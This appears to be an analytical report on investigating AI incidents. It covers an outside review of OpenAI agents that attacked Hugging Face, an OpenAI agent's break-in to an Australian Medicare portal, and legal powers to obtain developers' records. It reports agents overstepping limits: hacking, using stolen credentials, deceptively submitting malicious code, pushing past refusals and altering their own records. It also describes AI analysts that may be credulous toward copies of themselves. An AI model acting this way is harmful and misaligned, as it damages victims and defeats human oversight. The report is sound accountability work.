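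The investigators used the new transcripts to correct some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was part of the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. A report based on the first two visits would have been wrong about who was coordinating the work, even if it had stated its limits accurately. The larger set also showed that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and the investigators could not rule out alterations they had missed. Cotra told The Indian Express that the investigators understood some of the main points about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

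The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, because OpenAI supplied only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. However, the hidden-time tests overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours, which matters when determining which of two agents had an idea first.

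### Tracing 100 messages

To check whether the final set was complete, the investigators again drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding pieces of files. An AI agent searched every transcript for the action that wrote each message. If many of the agents involved were missing from the set, many messages would have no author in it.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six it found an agent in the set that had clearly or probably written the message, but not the action itself. In most of those cases the transcript broke off too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset. One message had no traceable author. (The rows of the report's table add up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

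Agents in the set wrote an estimated 99% of the messages, but the transcripts show only 93% being written. Wijk and colleagues put the first figure at "well over 95%" and the second at a bit over 90%.

A sample of 100 can't establish either figure exactly. Suppose the agents in the set had really written only 95.3% of the messages, so that each message drawn had a 4.7% chance of having no author there. The chance of getting a sample with at most one such message is:

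0.953^100 + 100 × 0.047 × 0.953^99 = 0.8% + 4.0% = 4.8%

If the true share were 95.3% or lower, a result as good as the real one would have been quite unlikely, so 95.3% is the lower 95% confidence bound. A two-sided interval, which also allows for the true share being higher than the sample suggests, starts at 94.6%. The sample supports "about 95% or more" a little better than "well over 95%", although 99% is the best single estimate. The same one-sided calculation for the 93 exact matches gives a lower bound of about 87%. If the investigators had traced 1,000 messages and failed on ten, the lower bound for authorship would have risen to 98.3%.

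The check measures how much is missing but not how important the missing material is. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files, and an agent that sent 300 of them would account for less than half a percent. If OpenAI's search had missed that agent's transcript, a random sample of 100 messages would have about a 62% chance of including none from that agent. Yet a few hundred messages were enough to coordinate a large part of the cheating. Investigators who repeat the method could also trace a second sample, drawn from the most influential messages.

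OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the check can't detect an agent missing from both. Agents also used other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board captured at least 95% of the messages sent through its software store, and the investigators found this plausible but didn't examine it closely. Still, the order in which the data arrived gives some reassurance. The investigators had the full board two weeks before they got the larger set of transcripts, and they chose the sample themselves. To deceive them, someone would have had to edit the board in July to match what was left out of the transcripts in August.

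### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which AI models read and write. At a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would fill about 10,000 novels. The three investigators say that doing the work by hand in six days would have been "completely infeasible", so they handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

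The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow. The investigators could check only some of them and caught several errors late. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. The investigators also ran searches on large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

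More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The anecdotes in the report are therefore likely to make the agents look more reasonable or better organised than they were.

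Some findings depend more on these analysts than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board is close to the 1,196 transcripts that a plain text search returned. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI search that had to judge what counted as taking part. AI also traced the 100 messages, and when OpenAI rechecked the earlier sample, it found twice as many authors as the investigators' analyst had. Missed matches of that kind would make the final set look less complete than it was, while wrong matches would make it look more complete.

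The investigators noticed no lies from their AI analysts but were not confident that they would have detected one, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also reports. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks there may be one in future investigations. One precaution would be to have a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis. That model might have some of the same weaknesses, but it would be less likely to share any bias the analysts have towards copies of themselves.

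### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. It commented on drafts four times in August before the report came out on the 26th, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

The largest cut the report describes was to quotations from the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text an AI model writes before it acts. The investigators' private version for OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of it. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest, marking where they were unsure of the meaning. As with a declassified summary, readers can't check whether the original wording supports a paraphrase. This matters most when judging whether agents meant to deceive anyone, because the conclusion can depend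 on a single ambiguous word.

OpenAI usually gave intellectual property, not security, as its reason for withholding information. It removed some quantities, part of an agent's name, and some details of how it had trained and used HPIM for this reason. The investigators also left out a few search terms because the terms named outside companies that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Commercial secrecy is a believable motive, since competitors can learn from a model's raw reasoning and even train their own models on it. But commercial secrecy is usually easier to accommodate than military secrecy, because the damage is mostly financial and a contract can provide for compensation. Inspectors working under the Chemical Weapons Convention already enter chemical plants that hold many trade secrets.

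The investigators begin the report with what they call a redaction summary statement. In it, they state that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each important redaction. The statement is where the investigators would have reported any failure to agree.

The statement is useful because its writers knew what OpenAI had cut. As trusted readers of the redactions, they can give an assurance that is much more credible than one from the company. But it applies only to their own conclusions, and so only to the seven questions. It doesn't cover records that OpenAI never showed them, or OpenAI's other comments on the drafts, after which the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't tell from the published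 text that a sentence was softened, though they can sometimes see where a number was removed.

Such a statement is informative only if the investigators are free to publish an unfavourable one. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in a separate pilot review, held from 21 July to 11 August, of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page version and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. Readers therefore cannot conclude anything from the absence of complaints about redactions in that summary.

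### Critics of the investigation

Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was more useful for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. This is a strong point, because an agent that gains control of the developer's systems, rather than only escaping its test and breaking into an outside company, may be able to interfere with the people and tools meant to stop it.

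Readers raised further objections in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the discussion forum LessWrong. One said that the team was far too small and its remit too narrow, and that using a participating model as the analyst would fail completely if such models were really conspiring. Another refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could cut text, end the arrangement or decline to invite anyone next time. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has in air accidents, with a legal duty on companies to accept this after serious incidents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access.

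The investigators had anticipated some of this. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was under way, and called the result a strong precedent. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry.

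Their reply is persuasive about whether to do the work. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to give METR any access in July, and if the team had insisted on full access, the public might have had only the company's own account. The reply is less persuasive as a defence of the terms, because other developers can now point to a respected investigation in which the company set the dates, excluded its own conduct and edited the text. The admission about judgement calls also means that any bias probably favours OpenAI, so readers can trust the report's criticism of the company somewhat more than its milder findings.

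Wider access would carry its own risks. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that a bug had made some of its unpublished evaluation data accessible to outsiders. Better security would reduce that risk. The risk is a reason to keep sensitive records on the developer's premises, but it does little to justify a ban on questions about training.

### Comparison with an inquiry between states

The investigation worked much like one by a commission that depends on a government's consent. OpenAI decided what the investigators could ask, let them read the records on its own premises, and chose the first documents they saw, as US officials did when a Dutch prosecutor came to check their evidence on flight MH17. Unlike visitors to an ordinary reading room, the team could also run new searches and calculations on the raw data.

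OpenAI had more control over the findings than one side has in most disputes between states. After the shooting of Nicola Calipari, Italy and the United States each published its own report. Here, OpenAI wrote one report and could redact the other, which came from an outside team at METR. That team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it chose those advisers too. Hugging Face, the victim, had no member on METR's team, whereas Annex 13 lets the state that registered a crashed aircraft send a representative to the investigation.

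There was also less outside evidence than in the Cheonan case, where civilian instruments had recorded the explosion. Hugging Face's own logs help to date the attack and show what the intruders reached. But an investigator who wanted to know why the agents attacked had to rely on OpenAI's systems, which held the only record of the agents' reasoning and of most of their messages.

In other ways an AI developer's records are easier to investigate than a navy's. The holder can copy them without damaging them and can run a text search on all of them, which is rarely possible with paper archives. Investigators can also measure what is missing, as was done by tracing 100 messages. The model may even be available for another test, since OpenAI says that it encrypted HPIM, which suggests that the model still exists. Investigators could then test how it responds to a different warning, which they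 cannot do with a dead pilot. An agreement to preserve the model would have required little of the company and would let a later team run the experiments that this one could not.

A company also lacks the sovereignty that prevented the Yugoslavia tribunal from threatening Croatia with punishment. METR could not threaten OpenAI with punishment either, but a court in the company's own country can.

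## Using legal powers to obtain an AI developer's records

METR's team could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it. Regulators, police and legislators can demand records from a company, and if it refuses they can fine it or take it to court. But lawmakers created most of these powers for other purposes, such as checking that a product follows safety rules or that an advertisement is true. A power that clearly covers a company's safety manual may therefore not cover the transcript of one agent's run.

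The table compares the main powers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission question developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American consumer protection agency. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents.

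| Power | Who may use it | Records it reaches | What the company may keep back | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Technical documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and the model itself | Little from the Commission, which must keep trade secrets confidential | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
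| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony about suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Legally privileged material, and anything the FTC or a court agrees to drop | The FTC asks a federal court for an order, and disobeying the order is contempt |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee of the Senate or House | Documents and testimony on a subject Congress could legislate on | Material under constitutional privileges, and other material if the committee agrees | A contempt vote, then action by prosecutors or a court |
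| SB 53 | California's emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A New York state office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | Safety plans and incident reports | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
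| Australian criminal investigation | Police, usually with a warrant | Evidence of the suspected offence | Records abroad, unless another country helps | Prosecution of people within Australia's reach |

### Models that nobody can buy

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, and for any additional information needed to judge compliance. This could include an agent's log. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface and even for source code. That access would allow the kind of experiment that METR's team could not run on HPIM, OpenAI's internal research model.

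HPIM's records are harder to obtain under the act because the model was never on sale. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent working on the live internet was being tested in such conditions. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI could reply that an internal training exercise doesn't meet that definition. The Commission would have a better claim to records about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack.

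The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incomplete or misleading information. This is probably more useful than the penalty for refusing, because a developer rarely needs to refuse outright when it can run a poor search and send the results. The first search OpenAI ran for METR's team missed most of the attack, apparently without any intent to hide it.

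Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, and to request only the data they strictly need. This addresses much of a developer's concern about commercial secrecy, but limits what the Commission can disclose. It may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Members of a joint investigation who want to use the Commission's material should negotiate that arrangement before an incident.

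### American demands for documents

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the demands. It cites Axios for the detail that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists marketing materials.

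The FTC might use the marketing materials to connect the incidents to consumer protection. If a company advertised safeguards that its own logs showed were failing, it may have deceived its customers, and the logs would be relevant evidence. The agency has a weaker claim to records that show only how an agent broke into somebody else's server. A company can object, first to the FTC and then in court, that such records have nothing to do with consumers, and the dispute can take months even if the company loses.

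The FTC also planned to send demands to third parties. This could help if another company has a copy of the records, as Hugging Face did of its own logs. The demands could also reach outside investigators, whose private notes and drafts may contain passages the developer cut from a public report. A developer that expects this will share less in voluntary investigations. The FTC should therefore ask the developer first and turn to the outside investigators only if the developer has lost the records or seems to be hiding some.

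In 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days. It also asked what they had given any other government, including foreign ones, in investigations of the same subject. That question is worth copying because the answer would let an investigator compare what a company gave each government and notice if one received less.

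The power to compel the companies to testify before Congress belongs to congressional committees, although CBS News attributed it to the FTC. An FTC demand obtains testimony for the agency's own investigators. A Senate committee can question an executive on television and publish the documents it obtains, whereas the FTC normally keeps such material confidential during an investigation. A committee chair can also request records by letter, without a subpoena, but a company that ignores the letter is not in contempt.

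State prosecutors can obtain records by suing. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the FTC's demands became public. If the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the states can use discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A judge can restrict who sees those documents. Discovery is slow, but if a log is missing, the states can ask the judge to order a new search.

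President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News describes as coordinating with the federal government on AI and engaging with consumers and others. Such a body can receive incident reports, but it can demand logs only if a law gives it that power. Engadget reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force and that the group seems aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. This gives critics a reason to watch how far the FTC pursues its demands, though it doesn't show that he will go easy on the companies.

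### Redactions under California law

Of these laws, SB 53 comes closest to the redaction rules that a good founding agreement would contain. A developer may redact the documents it must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would have been long enough for the China Eastern flight data but not for the Korean airliner's tapes.

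These duties apply only to the developer's own published safety documents. They did not cover OpenAI's cuts to the METR team's report, and they give the public no right to read the stored text. Their main benefit is that the developer keeps the text, so a court can order the developer to produce it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the RAISE Act allows only 72 hours. The report doesn't have to include the underlying logs. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and very large harms. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the Hugging Face agents' changes to their own records would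 qualify.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

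The best public chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which is run by Services Australia, a government agency. Two of the later dates in the table come from Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

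| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reports of security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
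| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. Up to 54 days passed before its security team recorded the break-in, and the company waited at least another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The security team had known about the break-in for weeks by then, but that doesn't establish that Altman knew.

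Australia also lost time. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but Services Australia did not contact the company for 12 days. Staff understandably wanted first to confirm that the flaw was real. They could still have asked OpenAI on the first day to preserve the agent's transcript and send a copy, which would have done no harm if the report had turned out to be false.

SB 53 would probably not have produced an earlier warning, even if Australia had been entitled to one, because nobody died or was hurt and the agent got around a government website's controls, not OpenAI's. The incident was too small for existing reporting laws, but investigators can still learn a lot from it about how a model behaves when someone refuses it access.

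### What Australia could find out for itself

A web server normally records the requests it receives and the replies it sends, but not the visitor's reasons for making the requests. The table lists what each side's records could show, assuming both kept ordinary logs.

| Question | Services Australia's systems | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the portal have a flaw? | Yes, as staff confirmed by testing it | How the agent found the flaw |
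| What did the agent read and write? | Requests and changed files, if the logs survived | Every command and the output it received |
| Who was the visitor? | A network address | Which model and which run |
| What was its task? | Nothing | The full instructions |
| Did it understand that it had been refused? | The refusals the server sent | The agent's reasoning after each refusal |
| Had other agents done the same? | Suspicious visits, if staff knew what to look for | A search across all runs |
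| When did OpenAI find out? | Only the date of the email | Internal messages and review notes |

Services Australia could establish the flaw without OpenAI, and it advised the government that the agent had written files to an internal server. This matches OpenAI's email, in which the company said its model had created a small test file and read it back. The match is useful confirmation because each party had its own record of the act.

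The two accounts may differ about credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials or patient records. But Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The article is a brief secondary account and could be mistaken. The two statements could also rest on different definitions, since the model could have read a password in a settings file without using it. Someone with the full transcript could settle the question by checking the output of each command.

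Albanese said that the portal's blocks were telling the agent no and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Server logs could show that the portal sent the refusals, but not whether the agent took them as a prohibition or as a technical fault to work around. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because clearer error messages might help if the agent mistook the refusals for a fault but would do little if it recognised a prohibition and carried on anyway. Only the agent's chain of thought could help investigators tell which happened, and even that may not faithfully reflect why the agent acted.

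The known number of affected websites also depended on what OpenAI disclosed. In September Albanese named three other sites that the company's agents might have visited, and Marles said the visits appeared "entirely normal" and that the agents had accessed only public information. The tabled documents suggest that this description was too favourable for the health institute, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

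That article covers a hearing in Sydney, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave evidence to the parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. His answer about discovery is the strongest argument for mandatory reporting, because a government can't use a power to demand logs of an incident it doesn't know about.

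A victim that is notified late can also lose its own evidence. Many organisations delete server logs after a few weeks or months, and Services Australia first read about the break-in 84 days after it happened. If its logs had been deleted by then, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account even for what happened on its own machine.

OpenAI told the press in September that it was "providing technical information to support their investigations", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. "Technical information" could mean anything from a network address to a complete transcript. Australia could have removed the doubt by publishing an inventory of what it received, listing each record's type, the dates it covered and whether OpenAI had edited it. Such an inventory need not reveal the flaw or any trade secret.

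Demanding everything would have created a different problem, the cost of reviewing it. OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, with some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A regulator reviewing the whole archive at the same pace would spend about $15 million a month. It would do better to demand the complete transcript of the known run first, and then have OpenAI search the rest under agreed terms and test a random sample for omissions, as METR's team did.

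### A review without published findings

The government commissioned a rapid review and released its terms of reference on 24 September. The *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked whether Australia's laws and procedures were fit to handle an incident involving AI. They covered reporting rules, AI firms' duty to share information, and whether criminal penalties were adequate. The review was meant to improve the government's arrangements, not to inquire fully into what the agent did and why. A separate forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, was to examine the affected systems.

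Services Australia took part in the review of an incident that it had been slow to escalate. It had to be involved because it knew the system, but its role gives outsiders good reason to want to see the review's evidence as well as its conclusions.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the findings or the report, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, citing the Guardian. Part of the report may describe unfixed weaknesses in government websites, which would be a sound reason to withhold those pages but not the whole report. The reviewers' account of who waited how long, for example, is unlikely to help hackers. The government had complained about OpenAI's slow disclosure, but it was now withholding information itself, and the public learned much of the detail from emails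 that a senator had to request.

Without the findings, readers can't tell which failure each recommendation is meant to fix. The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour and incidents where agents break into systems. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make such reports mandatory. That is accurate, because the government announced more than was recommended. But EconoTimes points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), published ten days later, reports that no change to the criminal law was in force and that there would be more consultation before legislation.

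The joint select committee released its final report soon afterwards and made 46 recommendations. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. It also wants to limit how authorities use incident reports. If the law requires a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not base a penalty on that information. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on other evidence.

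This limit should encourage companies to report early, before they have worked out whether they are to blame. But it also makes penalties harder to impose. Suppose a company reports that its agent read a password file. The regulator then needs the same fact from another source before it can impose a penalty, and the only other source may be the company's logs. Unless the regulator has a separate power to demand those logs, a prompt report could protect the company from any penalty.

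### Why these powers weaken at borders

OpenAI's records are in the United States, or at least controlled by an American company. An Australian committee can summon a witness in Sydney but can't enforce a summons in San Francisco. Kwon flew in because OpenAI chose to send him, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported in advance. A company that wants to do business in a country has good reason to cooperate, but it also chooses which executive to send and which documents he brings.

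Criminal law reaches further in principle, since countries have treaties for collecting evidence on each other's behalf. But police need a criminal investigation to invoke them, and the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun one because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. The government had set up a taskforce to consider whether the agent's access broke the law. The answer may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, and the evidence of that is in OpenAI's files, which police could not seek until someone reported a crime. Services Australia, as the victim, could have made that report. No court or police investigation had tested whether the access was legal, so HeadTopics goes too far in stating that the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law".

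Even with an investigation open, Australian police probably could not have used the quickest route to OpenAI's records. That route is an agreement that since January 2024 has let Australian authorities seek electronic data directly from American service providers in serious criminal cases. But the American law behind it, the CLOUD Act, forbids foreign governments from intentionally targeting US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States. Police could use the agreement to get a foreign hacker's messages from an American provider, but not to get OpenAI's records if the company were a suspect. They would have to ask the US Justice Department to gather the evidence under a mutual assistance treaty, which is slower and lets American officials decide what to send.

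Australia's consumer regulator might have a better partner in the FTC. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to share its files with foreign agencies and use its powers to gather evidence for them. The foreign case must concern fraud, deception or practices similar to those the FTC polices. An inquiry into whether OpenAI misled Australians about its safeguards might qualify, but one into computer trespass probably would not.

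The Commission has an advantage that Australia lacked in 2026, because the AI Act imposes duties on developers that sell models in Europe. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there who keeps the model's technical documentation available for ten years. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules. A developer can still keep its raw logs in California, but if it refuses to send them, it could be fined and lose access to the European market. Australia's planned regulator would have less leverage because its market is much smaller. The joint select committee's answer is to let laboratories that train models offshore satisfy the rules through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on another country's institute to read the records correctly, much as the Dutch relied on American officials to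 choose the MH17 documents.

Governments that distrust each other have far fewer ways to obtain an AI developer's records. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a channel can do what Australia badly needed and send a warning to a named official instead of a public inbox. It could also let one side ask whether an agent attacking its systems belongs to a company on the other side, and ask for the agent to be shut down.

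A line of communication between Washington and Beijing does not by itself give either government a right to a company's transcripts or a way to test the answers it receives. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could ask about the agent's instructions, and Washington could reply truthfully that they were harmless without showing them. Chinese investigators would be in the same position as the Dutch researchers who sent written questions about Ukraine's airspace. To help establish the facts without having to release transcripts, the two governments could agree that each will order its companies to preserve the records of any incident the other reports. They could also agree to exchange hashes of the files on the day of the report, so that any later change could be detected.

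## Setting up outside access to AI logs and evaluation data

Governments that agree to preserve an AI developer's records still have to decide who may read which ones. A login record from one server is mostly harmless, but a thief with a copy of the model could run it without safeguards. A single access rule would either withhold too much or release something dangerous, so investigators should sort the records by risk before they ask for access.

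### What each record shows

Besides transcripts, chains of thought and evaluation data, a developer holds system logs, which are automatic records of log-ins, connections and file changes. It also holds training data (the texts and exercises a model learned from) and model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves).

| Record | What investigators learn from it | Harm to others if published | Commercial value |
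|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What each agent did, and what it received back | Working attack methods, live passwords, personal data | Moderate |
| Chains of thought | What reasons the agent gave before it acted | Hazardous instructions, ways around monitors | High |
| System logs | When machines connected, and whether a transcript leaves something out | Network layout and weak points | Low |
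| Evaluation data | The agent's task, and what earned it a good score | Hazardous answers, test items that stop working | Moderate |
| Training data | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | Personal data, hazardous material | Very high |
| Model weights | How the model behaves in new experiments | Anyone could run the model without safeguards | Very high |

Investigators usually start with transcripts, but a transcript seldom explains why a model took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. For example, an agent that deletes a log may be hiding something, or it may be following an instruction to free up disk space. If there was such an instruction, it would be in the evaluation data,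 and investigators could remove it and run the model again to see whether it still deletes the log. Developers have an interest in finding benign explanations, so it is better if someone outside the company runs that experiment.

Investigators often need staff messages as well as AI records, because the messages may be the only evidence of when people at the company noticed a problem and what they decided to do about it.

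### Dangerous secrets and valuable ones

The transcript of an attack can contain everything needed to repeat it. According to The Decoder, the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a previously unknown software flaw and compromised credentials on four other platforms. The Indian Express reported that the agents also obtained secret keys that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the internet. Anyone with the raw transcripts could have tried any passwords in them that the owners had not yet changed.

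It is also hard to know which flaws are harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, found in the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team at first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. So a developer has a fair argument for withholding details of even minor flaws, but only until engineers fix them, and it should give a release date instead of refusing permanently.

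Hazardous content has no such date. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and nobody should publish answers that would help. A report can give the number of answers an expert judged dangerous without printing them. Whoever reads the answers must be a scientist who can tell a working recipe from a wrong one.

Personal data is usually easier to handle. Transcripts from public products include whatever customers typed, such as medical questions or complaints about a colleague. Deleting names may not be enough, since a job title and a small town can identify someone. But most investigations don't depend on who the customer was, so a reader can extract just the passages about the agent's actions.

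Test items lose their value once published, because the questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly measure memory. Publication does even more damage to a test for cheating, because a model that recognises it may behave well only during the test. Publishing items from either kind of test harms everyone who uses it, including other developers and governments. The holder can publish a few sample items, remove them from the test, and let investigators read the rest in private.

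Commercial secrecy protects the developer itself from loss. For example, a competitor that reads a list of training exercises might save months of work. To distinguish commercial harm from other harms, investigators can ask whether publication would still hurt someone if every competitor had signed an enforceable promise not to use the information. If so, the holder has a security or privacy reason to withhold it. Otherwise the reason is commercial, and investigators should expect to read the record even if the public can't.

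Model weights are dangerous and valuable, but investigators rarely need a copy. They can send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation published in June (METR, 2026). The access included the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

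### METR's two proposals

METR published a general proposal for investigating incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before its staff and OpenAI agreed on the questions for the Hugging Face investigation. METR wants independent researchers to lead the most serious investigations, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

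METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the agents' environments, and interview staff. They would also use classifiers to search the training data. An investigator might write a question such as "Does the agent use a password that nobody gave it?" and have an AI model answer it for every training record. Counting the hits would show how often similar behaviour had occurred during training.

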